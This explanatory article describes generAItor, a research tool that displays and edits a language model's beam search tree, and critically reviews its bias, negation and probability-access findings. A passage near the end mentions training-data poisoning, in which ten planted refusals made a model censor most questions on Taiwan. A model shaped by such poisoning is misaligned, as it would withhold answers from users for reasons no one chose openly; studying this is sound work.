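# generAItor: showing, comparing and editing a language model's beam search tree

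## Beam search and the idea of showing its tree

generAItor is a research tool that draws the alternatives a language model's search procedure kept while it was producing a text. It runs in a web browser. The user types the beginning of a sentence, and the tool shows the possible continuations as a branching tree, with the probability of each step marked on the branches. From there the user can follow a continuation that the search gave up, stack trees from slightly different prompts for comparison, correct the text by hand, and train the model further on the corrected version. Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2024), in *generAItor*, call this way of working "tree-in-the-loop", because the user reads, extends and changes the model's output through the tree. Their field is visual analytics, which combines computation with interactive graphics so that people can analyse data themselves.

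### How beam search builds a tree

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure then uses these probabilities to choose tokens, and different procedures can produce different texts from the same model.

The obvious procedure is to take the likeliest token every time. Its weakness is that it never looks past the next token, so a strong first word can lead into a weak continuation. Beam search reduces this risk by carrying several partial texts forward at once. The user first fixes a number k, the beam width. At each step the algorithm extends every partial text it holds by the possible next tokens, computes the probability of each result, keeps the k most probable and drops the rest. The probability of a partial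 text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

An example with invented numbers and k = 2 shows the effect. Suppose the prompt is "The" and every word is a single token. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over words too unlikely to matter. After "The cat", the most likely words are "sat" (0.4) and "ran" (0.3). After "The dog", they are "ran" (0.7) and "sat" (0.2). At the third step, "The dog ran" can continue with "home" (0.6) or "off" (0.4), and "The cat sat" can continue with "down" or "still" (0.5 each).

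| Step | Partial text | Calculation | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cat | 0.5 | 0.50 | yes |
| 1 | The dog | 0.4 | 0.40 | yes |
| 2 | The dog ran | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 | yes |
| 2 | The cat sat | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 | yes |
| 2 | The cat ran | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 | no |
| 2 | The dog sat | 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.08 | no |
| 3 | The dog ran home | 0.28 × 0.6 | 0.168 | yes |
| 3 | The dog ran off | 0.28 × 0.4 | 0.112 | yes |
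| 3 | The cat sat down | 0.20 × 0.5 | 0.10 | no |
| 3 | The cat sat still | 0.20 × 0.5 | 0.10 | no |

Always taking the most likely next word would have produced "The cat sat", with a probability of 0.20. After two steps, beam search ranks "The dog ran" first, at 0.28, because it kept "dog" even though "cat" was more likely. At the third step, both continuations of "The dog ran" are more likely than both continuations of "The cat sat". The search therefore drops "The cat sat" and, if it stops here, outputs "The dog ran home".

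The beam search tree records these steps. In the example, the root is "The", and its children are "cat" and "dog". Below "cat" is "sat", below "dog" is "ran", and below "ran" are "home" and "off". The path that ends in "home" is the main branch, which becomes the output text, and its last node is the head. "The cat sat" stays in the tree as a runner-up branch that stops one level short. "The cat ran" does not appear because the search never kept it, so a reader of the tree cannot tell what would have followed. If the model had given "away" a probability of 0.95 after "The cat ran", that text would have scored about 0.14 and taken second place from "The dog ran off", and a search with a beam width of 3 would have found it.

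Sampling, the main alternative to beam search, picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a different text each time. It follows a single path and keeps no other ranked candidates to show as a tree.

### What the authors set out to fix

Most interfaces show only the finished text. A person reading "The dog ran home" in a chat window cannot see that "cat" was the more likely first word, or how close another ending came to being chosen. Spinner and colleagues say that the usual ways of working with language models lack explainability, comparability and adaptability.

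The generAItor paper uses "explainability" in two senses. The first is a general understanding of how a language model works. The paper criticizes mainstream reporting for often failing to explain the basic mechanism of predicting which token is likely to come next. The second is an understanding of a particular output, including how certain the prediction was and what the alternatives were. If a user sees that the model gave a stated fact a low probability, that is a hint that the fact may be a hallucination, an invention that sounds right.

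Comparability is the ability to put several outputs side by side and see how they differ. generAItor gives the example of a linguist who inserts names typical of different ethnic groups into one prompt and compares the predictions for signs of bias. Adaptability is the user's ability to change an unsatisfactory text. According to generAItor, a ChatGPT user can only rephrase the prompt and hope for a better result. The tool is meant to let the user correct a made-up fact on the spot, or choose another branch, and then make the change last by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of new text.

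generAItor is meant for two narrow groups, since its authors do not expect the average user to spend time on any of this. The first group is non-experts who are curious about language models but have no background in computational linguistics. They may be experts in something else, such as a journalist who writes about the technology or a writer who wants text in a certain style. The second group is linguistic experts, who study the models' behaviour and look for grammatical patterns, defects and biases. Both groups use the same tree, but the features for guided writing mainly serve the non-experts and those for comparison mainly serve the linguists. These features are in separate panels that a user can switch on, switch off and move around the screen.

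generAItor's design reflects a view that Spinner sets out in his doctoral thesis, *Visual, Interactive Deep Model Debugging* (2024), which brings the system together with his two earlier ones, explAIner and iNNspector. The earlier systems help developers examine the workings of neural networks, including their architecture. Spinner argues that nearly all large language models share one architecture, the transformer, so the differences between them depend more on training data, and the natural things to examine are a model's input and output. Both are text, which people can read without special training. This makes the approach accessible, but it doesn't show the internal computation that produces the probabilities.

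### Earlier displays of the search tree

Researchers had drawn beam search trees before generAItor, mostly to examine machine translation. *Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2017) showed the tree together with the model's attention, the weights that govern how much each source word counts towards each translated word. Users could adjust both in real time.

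A year later, Hendrik Strobelt and colleagues published *Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018), a tool for debugging models that turn one sequence of words into another. One of its two main views follows a translation through the stages of the model, showing the attention weights, the most likely words at each step and, at the bottom, the beam search tree. The other view relates the current example to similar ones in the training data. The tree is one of several aids for finding where a translation went wrong. Spinner also lists a translation system by Munz and colleagues, which let users make basic edits to the tree's nodes and could apply a correction to the rest of a document collection.

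In *GenNI*, Strobelt, Kinley and colleagues (2021) moved from translation to writing descriptions of data tables. Models for this task often produce misleading or unexpected sentences when users can't control them, so they used a model with explicit control states that let a person direct the text. According to Spinner, the system applies the user's constraints to the beam search tree. He objects that users must know beforehand how they want to control the output, because they cannot change the model's state during generation.

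Researchers had therefore already drawn beam search trees and made them editable before 2024. generAItor was new in making the tree the main workspace for open-ended text generation, where there is no source sentence or table to check the result against. It also added colours for related meanings and for positive or negative tone, comparison of trees from varied prompts, and fine-tuning of the model on edited text. Spinner also cites a survey of visual explanation tools for neural networks that found few based on trees, which supports his case that the idea was underused.

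### Publication and division of labour

Spinner and colleagues submitted the generAItor paper on 18 July 2023, revised it twice and had it accepted on 30 January 2024. Spinner posted a copy on arXiv that March, and the final version appeared in *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*, volume 14, issue 2, in June 2024. The footer of the arXiv copy wrongly names the *Journal of the ACM*, an error that may appear in citations.

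Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2023) released a companion paper, *Revealing the Unwritten*, as a preprint in October 2023, while the first paper was still under review. They apply the tool to known difficulties with prompts, such as a model's sensitivity to small changes in wording or its poor handling of "not". They argue for showing the tree because the final output alone cannot show how severe such a problem is in a model, since the search has already discarded the other candidates. In July 2025, Spinner, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2025) presented a revised version under the same title as a system demonstration at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in Vienna. Its abstract calls the approach "explorative" and no longer mentions the quantitative demonstration of the tree's value promised in the 2023 abstract.

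Spinner's thesis describes who did what. He had the initial idea of using a picture of the beam search tree to explain how a model generates text, led the project, wrote most of the paper and programmed most of the system. Tobias Stähle and Rebecca Kehlbeck also worked on the implementation. Kehlbeck developed the features that use an ontology, a structured network of concepts: a map of the topics in the generated text, and a function that suggests replacement words from a chosen domain. She also built the UpSet plot, a chart of overlaps between sets, which shows the words that several trees share. Rita Sevastjanova contributed to the writing, and Daniel Keim and Oliver Deussen commented on drafts.

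El-Assady, by the same account, took an advisory role and helped shape both the system and the paper. She had advised Spinner throughout his doctorate and was the second referee of his thesis. She was more directly involved in conceiving the companion paper. The idea for it came from discussions between her, Spinner, Sevastjanova and Andreas Spitz, who joined the team for that work. On this evidence, generAItor was not El-Assady's invention, although it fits closely with arguments she has made elsewhere.

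### El-Assady's reasons

Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022) made the earliest of these arguments in *Beware the Rationalization Trap*, a position paper for a workshop on communication between people and AI, the year before the team submitted its manuscript. They start from the fact that everyone who uses language has an intuitive sense of how it works. They hold that a language model learns the form of language without its meaning. When an explanation of the model's behaviour has gaps, people fill them from their own knowledge of language and the world, and so credit the model with reasons it did not have. The paper calls this rationalization.

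Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that, to avoid the trap, an explanation must represent the model's behaviour truthfully, be complete, and take account of the user's mental model, the picture of language the user already has. They work through the combinations in a decision tree. A truthful and complete explanation succeeds if it matches what the user believes, or if the user is willing to change that belief. If the user refuses, rationalization begins despite the good explanation. An untruthful explanation does most damage when the user trusts it. A sceptical user avoids the false belief but learns nothing about the model. An incomplete explanation can lead to any of these results, and Sevastjanova and El-Assady concede that most explanations are incomplete.

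The paper is a thought experiment and reports no study of its own, so the decision tree is a set of plausible claims about how people react. For evidence, Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite other researchers, including Lai and Tan, who found in 2019 that explanations could raise people's trust in a model's predictions even when the explanations were random heatmaps. They also cite a survey of more than 200 papers on explaining language technology. About 44% of these used methods that score each input word for its importance to the prediction, and fewer than 1% used counterfactuals, which show how a different input would have changed the result. Yet people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Sevastjanova and El-Assady therefore recommend contrastive explanations, systems that let users explore freely, and questions that check what users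 have understood.

A beam search tree partly meets this demand, since every runner-up branch is a "something else" that the search had kept. Spinner and colleagues cite the 2022 paper to defend their design and go further, claiming that the tree "neither neglects important information nor induces false rationalization". They base this claim on the fact that the tree directly represents the search algorithm, but representing the algorithm is narrower than explaining the model that supplies the probabilities.

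El-Assady placed the tool in a wider programme in a 2026 talk, *Humans, Machines, and the Space Between*. Her premise is that every modern profession relies on precise tools, while those for working with AI are still blunt. Her remedy is "low-level contextual instrumentation", which she divides into inspection, which means examining a model's internal states and decisions; steering through human feedback; accompaniment, which concerns when a person or a machine should step in; and grounding, which means recording people's unspoken knowledge in a form that others can check. She puts generAItor and its successor TreeTracer under inspection, although the editing and retraining functions would fit her description of steering just as well.

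In the talk, El-Assady also explains why she would want a person to work on single tokens when a model can write a page unaided. She wants a collaboration that falls between fully manual and fully automatic analysis. Under the heading "Productive Friction", she rejects full automation as a goal because "full speed in the wrong direction is just a faster way to fail". Elsewhere in the talk, she states the principle of getting the greatest gain from the least human feedback. A tool in which the user reads and corrects a text token by token has to satisfy both demands.

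## Reading one tree: what it shows and what it explains

generAItor draws the tree from left to right. The prompt stands at the left as the root, and each further node holds a piece of text that the search added. Spaces and line breaks appear as visible signs, since a reader would otherwise miss them. The width of each edge, and the number printed on it, give the probability that the node follows the one before it. This is the probability of a single step, so anyone who wants to know how likely a whole branch is has to multiply the numbers along it. The widest edge at a fork therefore need not lead to the output. In the example from the previous section, the edge to "cat" is wider than the edge to "dog" (0.5 against 0.4), yet the output runs through "dog".

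The tool labels the head and puts a grey background behind the main branch. Because a long text is hard to read node by node, a separate panel shows the same branch as running text. The runner-up branches stay on screen and end where the search dropped them.

A dotted edge marks a repeated sequence of nodes, so the user can quickly spot repetitive text. Edges can also be coloured by the sentiment of the whole text up to that point, green for positive and red for negative. Spinner and colleagues added this after a participant in their user study said that the generated text sounded rather negative. The colour comes from a separate classifier, which is based on the language model RoBERTa and was trained on social media posts. The colour is therefore that classifier's estimate, often made from an unfinished sentence.

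A search with a beam width of 5 that runs for 100 steps can produce up to 500 nodes, so the tool has several ways to shrink the displayed tree. The collapsed view hides all the text and shows only the tree's shape. The semi-collapsed view shows text only for words on a list the user has chosen. The user can also pick a node and display only what follows it. In the 2025 version, Spinner and colleagues added an option to merge a run of tokens without forks into a single node.

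### How keywords get their colours

The nodes can have colours of their own, which stand for meaning. The tool assigns them in four steps:

1. YAKE, a program that extracts keywords, picks the important single words from the texts in the tree. Words such as "the" stay uncoloured.
2. GPT-2 processes each keyword, and the tool takes the word's embedding from layer 11 of the model. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a token in its context, and here it has 768 entries. If a keyword consists of several tokens, the tool averages their embeddings.
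3. UMAP, a method for turning long lists of numbers into points on a plane while keeping similar ones close together, reduces the 768 numbers to two. The team fitted this projection in advance to keywords from 150,000 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, a public dataset.
4. The tool rescales the two numbers and looks up the colour at that position on a two-dimensional colour map.

Related words tend to get similar colours, and a change of colour along a branch suggests a change of subject. A side panel shows the colour map with the keywords placed on it, and hovering over a branch draws a line through its keywords in order. The same word, such as "walk", can have different colours in different places because its embedding depends on the context.

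One of the linguists who tried the tool liked getting an overview from the highlighted words alone. However, the colours are much less exact than the probabilities on the edges. The projection loses information by reducing 768 numbers to two, so two words may share a colour without being close in meaning. It must also be recomputed for each new model. For models that keep their embeddings private, Spinner and colleagues suggest using another transformer's, but the colours would then show how that other model represents the words.

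### What the runner-up branches contain

Showing the runner-up branches is useful only if they contain something worth reading. Spinner and colleagues tested this in their 2023 preprint, and the experiment also appears in Spinner's thesis and in an appendix to the 2025 paper. They gave two prompts to BLOOM and RedPajama, open models with three billion parameters each. One prompt was "John works as", with "Jessica" as a variant, and the other was "World economy is strongly dependent of some countries, such as". They ran the search to lengths of 25, 50 and 100, and counted the nodes that matched a list of occupations or a list of countries.

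To sort these counts, they gave every node a rank. The root has rank 0. At each fork, the algorithm orders the children by the length of the longest branch below each one, breaking ties by that branch's probability. The first child inherits its parent's rank, the second gets that rank plus 1, the third plus 2, and so on. In the example tree, "dog", "ran" and "home" have rank 0. "Cat" has rank 1 because its branch stopped earlier, and "sat" inherits that rank. "Off" also has rank 1 because it comes after "home" in the order at the last fork.

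These are the counts for the longest texts (n = 100):

| Rank | Occupations, BLOOM | Occupations, RedPajama | Countries, BLOOM | Countries, RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (main branch) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 27 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 41 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In RedPajama's tree of countries, 76 of the 103 matches lay outside the main branch. In all twelve combinations of prompt, model and length, the runner-up branches together held more matches than the main branch. Spinner and colleagues conclude that rank 1 contains the most keywords, more than the main branch (rank 0). That is true of ten combinations, but in the other two, RedPajama's occupations at lengths 25 and 50, ranks 0 and 1 tie at 4 each.

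A larger problem with the comparison is that rank 1 can contain more text than rank 0. In the example tree, rank 1 covers two separate branches, "cat sat" and "off", while rank 0 is always a single path. Spinner and colleagues do not divide the counts by the number of nodes in each rank, so the 41 countries in rank 1 may reflect more text rather than richer text. They also count every occurrence, so two branches that mention China add two matches, even if the main branch mentions it too. The experiment shows that the search discards many relevant words, but not how many of them are absent from the main branch.

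They also compared how probable the matches were. A branch's probability shrinks with every token, so a word at depth 60 would always look worse than one at depth 5. To correct for this, they used the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path, p^(1/d), where p is the probability of the branch up to the keyword and d is the keyword's depth. For "The dog ran home" it is 0.168^(1/3), or about 0.55. In RedPajama's tree of countries at length 100, the average was 0.420, 0.414 and 0.422 in ranks 0, 1 and 2, then fell to 0.337 and 0.027. For BLOOM's occupations it fell steadily, from 0.305 to 0.003.

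Spinner and colleagues infer that RedPajama's runner-up branches failed because of the tokens that came after the keywords. This may be right, but branches that separate late would have similar values on this measure anyway. If a runner-up leaves the main branch at the sixtieth token, the two share 59 of the 60 probabilities in the average.

The experiment also led to the advice that a beam width above 4 is rarely worth examining, because the extra branches end early and contain few keywords. This is reasonable for saving screen space but less secure as advice on how to set the search, because the algorithm assigns ranks in hindsight. "Dog" has rank 0 in the example, although it was second after the first step and a search with a beam width of 1 would have lost it. Likewise, the eventual winner of a search with k = 5 may have been fifth at some point. Settling this would require running the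 same prompts at several beam widths, which the team does not report doing.

### What the tree explains

Spinner and colleagues present the tree as an explanation of the model's decision process. They claim that it neglects no important information and invites no false rationalization. In one passage they leave out the word "important", making the stronger claim that the tree neglects no information.

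The tree can be trusted as a record of the search because it shows exactly which partial texts the algorithm kept, how probable each step was and where each branch ended. If the user turns on temperature, a setting that adds randomness to the choice of candidates, a second run may produce a different tree, but each tree is still an accurate record of its own run.

The tree does not show why the network gave "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. A test by Spinner and colleagues illustrates this limit. They were looking for "surface form competition", in which a model divides its probability among several wordings of the same answer, so that each looks unlikely. One question, taken from earlier work on the subject, asks what a man should use to submerge himself in water and offers a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. GPT-2 ranked the coffee cup first, and RedPajama the cup. The tree shows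 that a wrong answer ranked first, but a model that had simply failed to understand the question could have produced the same tree. The effect did not appear with a second question from the same work, on the most populous nation in North America, where both models ranked "U.S. of A." above "Canada". The tree does not explain why the two cases differ.

Surface form competition also makes low probabilities harder to interpret. Two thin edges at a fork may mean that the probability is split between two different claims or between two wordings of the same claim. A low probability is therefore only a weak sign that a statement is invented.

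The tree also leaves out every token that the search did not keep, although GPT-2 assigns a probability to about 50,000 tokens at each step. One of the four linguists in the user study objected that this is misleading when the distribution is flat, meaning that many tokens have similar, low probabilities. If k is 3 and the edges at the first fork are labelled 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, nine tenths of the probability is missing from the tree, and the fourth token may be almost as likely as the third. An attentive reader could notice that the labels add up to far less than 1, but could not see how the rest is distributed. The linguist suggested showing the distribution over the "top 500 or whatever" on request, but the 2025 paper does not describe such a view.

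In the 2023 preprint, Spinner and colleagues wrote that the simplicity of beam search and of token probabilities helps to prevent misleading rationalizations. Their user studies did not measure whether people who read a tree rationalize less. Instead, they asked participants about matters such as ease of use and whether the tool helped them form new hypotheses. In the 2025 version, they still praise this simplicity but have removed the sentence about preventing misleading rationalizations, which leaves a claim that the evidence can support.

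### Beam search and deployed chat models

The tree's value as an explanation also depends on how widely developers use beam search. In 2024, Spinner and colleagues called it the most common algorithm for producing text from a language model's predictions, and the 2025 paper still calls it "prevalent". That claim is very doubtful for chat models. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), beam search works well where the input largely determines the output, as in translation, speech recognition and summarization, but poorly in open-ended writing.

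The reason is that the most probable text is usually not a typical one. Aboulalaâ illustrates this with a coin that lands on heads 90% of the time. The most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000, and a normal run contains around ten tails. A text made up of the most probable choice at every point is unusual in the same way, and it tends to be short, bland or repetitive. Some of the loops that generAItor marks with dotted edges may therefore come from the search rather than from a defect in the model. Spinner and colleagues mention badly chosen search settings as a possible cause, but the search method itself also tends to produce loops.

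Holtzman and colleagues described this problem in a 2020 paper and proposed top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling. The method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, then draws one of them at random. The set is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and large when the distribution is flat, the case that troubled the linguist. Aboulalaâ states that top-p is the default at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that developers of conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026, but cites no source for either claim.

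Researchers still use beam search. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) compares ways to generate text and includes beam search at widths from 3 to 50. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) uses it to improve estimates of a model's uncertainty, which is close to generAItor's purpose.

A beam search tree shows the continuations that beam search identifies as most probable under the model. If a chatbot samples its answer from the same model, the tree does not record how that answer was produced, and the answer may not appear in the tree at all. In the running example, beam search always outputs "The dog ran home", while plain sampling would produce it about one time in six. The tree is still useful for studying the model.

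### Access to token probabilities

generAItor can only draw a tree if the model's provider reveals the probabilities. On this point the team's publications disagree. The 2023 preprint says that the method needs the full probability distribution and so works only with open models. In the 2024 paper, Spinner and colleagues write that large parts of it would transfer to GPT-4, because OpenAI's programming interface reports the probabilities of the top tokens. The 2025 paper by Spinner and colleagues repeats the stricter statement from 2023.

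The 2024 statement describes the algorithm more accurately. To find the k best extensions of its partial texts, beam search needs only the k most probable next tokens for each one. An interface that reports 20 tokens per step is therefore enough for any beam width up to 20, if it also lets the user continue from a partial text. Such an interface could not show the top 500 tokens.

In practice, access to token probabilities has become less reliable with newer models. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user confirmed that GPT-4.1 nano returned 20 alternatives per token when requested. ("Logprobs" are the logarithms of the probabilities.) In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". (Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer.)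 That user expected the error for most of the GPT-5 series, but still got some probabilities from GPT-5.1. On its API reference page, *Create chat completion*, OpenAI says only that support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

Google, by contrast, added token probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that developers could now see why the model chose one word over another. This is the same overstatement as in the generAItor paper, because the probabilities show the alternatives but don't explain why the model preferred one of them. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had worked for preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro and then stopped. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt found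 it missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash but working in the older 2.5 Flash, although a user in the other thread had lost it on 2.5 as well.

Most of this evidence comes from individual users, but it suggests that a tree built on a commercial interface could stop working whenever the provider changes its policy. Users who run an open model themselves can read the whole distribution at every step.

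## Comparing trees from different prompts

A single tree shows how a model continued one prompt, but not which words in the prompt affected the continuation. If GPT-2 continues a sentence about Jessica with "nurse", the reader needs to see how it continues the same sentence about John to tell whether the name made a difference. generAItor's comparative mode builds one tree for each version of a prompt and stacks the trees on the screen.

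The user types the placeholder `<PH>` where the prompt should vary and supplies a list of replacements. The tool inserts each replacement, runs beam search with the same settings and highlights the replacement at the root of its tree. It switches temperature off in this mode, so any difference between the trees comes from the prompts. All the trees come from the currently loaded model, so the user cannot compare two models side by side.

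Word lists help the user find the differences. The tool has ready-made lists, such as male and female occupations, appearance, and positive and negative characteristics, and users can add their own. It puts a badge on every node that contains a listed word. For larger trees, it offers an UpSet plot, in which each row represents a tree and each column represents a combination of trees that have listed words in common. The tool shows these words and their counts below the plot. In one example, Spinner and colleagues replace `<PH>` in "`<PH>` is great. One could even say that" with John, Jayden and Jessica. The plot links Jessica to "beautiful" and the two male names to sports words such as "player" and "quarterback".

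### Gender bias in GPT-2

The main demonstration of this mode is a case study in which a linguist explores GPT-2 for patterns that a later, systematic test of bias should cover. Three prompts follow one another, each suggested by the results of the one before:

| Prompt | Male version | Female version |
|---|---|---|
| After receiving their degree, `<PH>` wants to become | John: a lawyer, but he is not sure he can afford it | Jessica: a nurse, but she does not know how to do it |
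| The reason `<PH>` did not become a doctor was | John: he was a man of God | Jessica: she was afraid of the consequences of her actions |
| The reason, why `<PH>` was afraid to become a doctor, was | Mr. Smith: he feared being accused of paedophilia | Mrs. Smith: she feared being accused of witchcraft |

The predictions of lawyer and nurse agree with earlier research on how language models link occupations to gender. The doubts that follow them in the text were unexpected, and they led the linguist to ask about reasons for not becoming a doctor. GPT-2's reason for Jessica was a fear, while its reason for John was a vocation. The third prompt already states that the person was afraid, so the model only had to fill in what the person feared. It therefore cannot confirm this pattern, although Spinner and colleagues write that it does.

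Each prompt also compares just one man with one woman. John is a biblical name, which may help explain "a man of God" regardless of what the model associates with men in general. Testing ten names of each gender would have helped to separate the effect of the name from that of gender. The case study is better evidence for its more modest aim of finding ideas for experiments, in this case on the dreams, fears and assumptions that a model attributes to people.

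The linguist then turned to function words, which carry little meaning themselves but can change the meaning of a sentence. After "`<PH>` is great. One could say that", GPT-2 tended to describe the men as sports players and the women as actresses. Adding "even" changed little, except that GPT-2 called Jessica the most beautiful woman in the world. With "However, one could say that", the model contradicted the opening praise. It still wrote mostly about sports players, but usually with "not", and some continuations contained insults such as "jerk". The edges changed from the positive colour to the negative one.

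A typical template test leaves one gap, as in "John works as a ___", and records which words the model puts there. A test like this would have missed some of the revealing words in the "however" trees, because they came sixth in some continuations and seventh in others. A test that counts words anywhere in the sentence would find "player", but it would treat "is not a great player" as a link between the name and sport.

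generAItor's own summaries have the second weakness too. The UpSet plot counts listed words whether or not "not" stands before them, and the semi-collapsed view hides "not" unless the user has put it on a list. It takes a person reading the branches to notice the negation. The start of the prompt is also still a template, and the change from "even" to "however" shows how much depends on its wording.

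### The 2025 prompting scenarios

All but one of the scenarios in the 2025 demonstration paper had already appeared in the 2023 preprint, with the same small models. Spinner and colleagues say in their ethics statement that the examples are local and that general claims would need statistical checks, but some of the paper's conclusions go further than this allows.

The best-supported finding is that a space at the end of a prompt can spoil the output. Spinner and colleagues asked RedPajama's 3-billion-parameter Instruct model for India's current GDP, ending the prompt with "A:" followed by no space, one space or two. Without a space the model gave a reasonable-looking answer, but with one space it produced endless line breaks. They suspect the cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It stores a space and a dollar sign together as one token, so when the prompt already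 ends in a space, the model can't use the token that would normally come next.

Later research supports this explanation. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that stop in the middle of an expected token. In one example, a small Llama model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002 after "natural language processin", because "processing" was always a single token in its training data. When models were asked to repeat a sentence and the prompt was cut off inside such a token, accuracy fell by 60 to 95 percentage points, and larger models did no better. The problem therefore comes from how software encodes the prompt, and is little evidence of how well the model understands the question.

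The evidence from the negation scenario is weaker. The team asked the same model which red berries grow on small, green bushes. Its three most likely answers included cranberries and strawberries but not raspberries. When they added "Do not use the word 'raspberries'", "raspberries" became the top prediction. Spinner and colleagues conclude that the model does not understand "not". In her 2026 talk, El-Assady presents the result as "Negation boosts the probability of unwanted tokens".

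To support this conclusion, the experiment also needed a prompt that mentions raspberries without forbidding them. "You may use the word 'raspberries'" might have had the same effect, since a word in the prompt often becomes more likely in the answer. In that case, mentioning the word would have caused the rise, and the negation would only have failed to prevent it. One more replacement in the comparative mode could have tested this.

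A much larger test suggests that the raspberry result is real but unusual. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 one-word questions, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. In 1,004 of them, the word had a probability below 0.2 before the ban, as "raspberries" probably did. The model's top answer obeyed the ban in 942 of these cases. In the other 62, the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average, as in the raspberry example. Rana also did not test mentioning the word without banning it, so the cause remains unknown.

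Newer models also usually obey such bans. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using certain others, as in the game Taboo. Gemma 3 4B succeeded 34.0% of the time when the prompt didn't list the words to avoid and 91.2% when it did. The open model gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% with reasoning on.

The paper also includes the two questions about surface form competition, but the one on North America did not reproduce the published effect. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explains that "bathtub", which is not one of the options, takes probability from "whirlpool bath". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that such competition cannot change the model's choice if all the unlisted answers together have less probability than the gap between the two leading options. If "cup" had 0.6 and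 "whirlpool bath" had 0.2, for example, at most 0.2 would be left for "bathtub" and all other answers, which is less than the gap of 0.4. A tree that contains both options gives the probabilities needed for this check, but the team does not report making it.

In another scenario, Spinner and colleagues compare the prompts "All women like to", "Some women like to" and "A few women like to". GPT-2 continued the first and third identically, while BLOOM continued all three differently. They take this to support the view that larger models handle such quantifiers better, although the two models also differ in their training data. They find BLOOM's continuations stereotyped, for instance that all women like to feel beautiful and confident in their own skin. They show no tree for "All men like to", so the reader cannot tell how much of this is specific to women.

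### A refusal from a DeepSeek model

The only new scenario in 2025 concerns DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on outputs of its larger reasoning model R1. Spinner and colleagues asked the model whether human surveillance is good or bad, and ended the prompt with the marker that opens its reasoning. The most likely output was "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Other branches argued about the Chinese government, and some tokens had probabilities above 99%. They infer that the developers fine-tuned the model on many repetitive examples, probably to enforce this behaviour, and that the bias is intentional.

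High probabilities are weak evidence of this. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many plausible next tokens a model has on average. Training a model to follow instructions and human preferences cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Near-certain tokens are therefore normal in such models on any subject. They are also normal inside any stock sentence. For example, few plausible continuations remain after "I am sorry, I cannot".

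For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions on topics sensitive in China that R1 itself censors. The small model censored only about 26 of them (0.26%). Some of its refusals used the same stock sentence, and Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that DeepSeek's training material for the model included a few censored answers. Very few would be enough, since another model censored 98.5% of their test questions on Taiwan after they added ten identically worded refusals about Taiwan to its 1,000 training examples.

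The small model may thus have picked up the refusal from R1 without anyone intending it. The two results are compatible because Naseh and colleagues sampled their answers, and a fixed sentence can be the most probable single output even if the model rarely produces it. The tree was useful for noticing the refusal, but determining what the developers intended would require evidence about the training data.

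### What four linguists did with the tool

Spinner and colleagues also watched four computational linguists, all new to generAItor, use the comparative mode. The sessions used pair analytics, in which a subject expert and someone who knows the tool work through a task together. The linguists spent 10 to 20 minutes investigating how RedPajama's 3-billion-parameter Instruct model handles negation, and another 10 to 20 minutes looking for biases in the Base model of the same size. Each session took 50 to 70 minutes, including the introduction and questionnaires.

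All four participants found the workspace intuitive and could work on their own after a minute or two. Three used the placeholder intensively, and one called it "very helpful in order to compare outputs resulting from different inputs". Two participants rarely used the word lists and the UpSet plot built around the placeholder, and the other two ignored them. Two participants kept inventing new prompts, while the other two were more reserved and needed guidance.

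The linguists also complained that some prompts made RedPajama produce only spaces and line breaks. The team kept them because removing them would have misrepresented the model. One participant wanted to compare models side by side.

The study is good evidence that linguists can use the comparative mode and that the placeholder is its most useful part. It had no control group working from plain text, so it cannot show that the trees led to better hypotheses. Participants neglected the UpSet plot, perhaps because the sessions were so short that they had too few trees to need a summary or too little time to learn the plot.

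### TreeTracer: many trees in one

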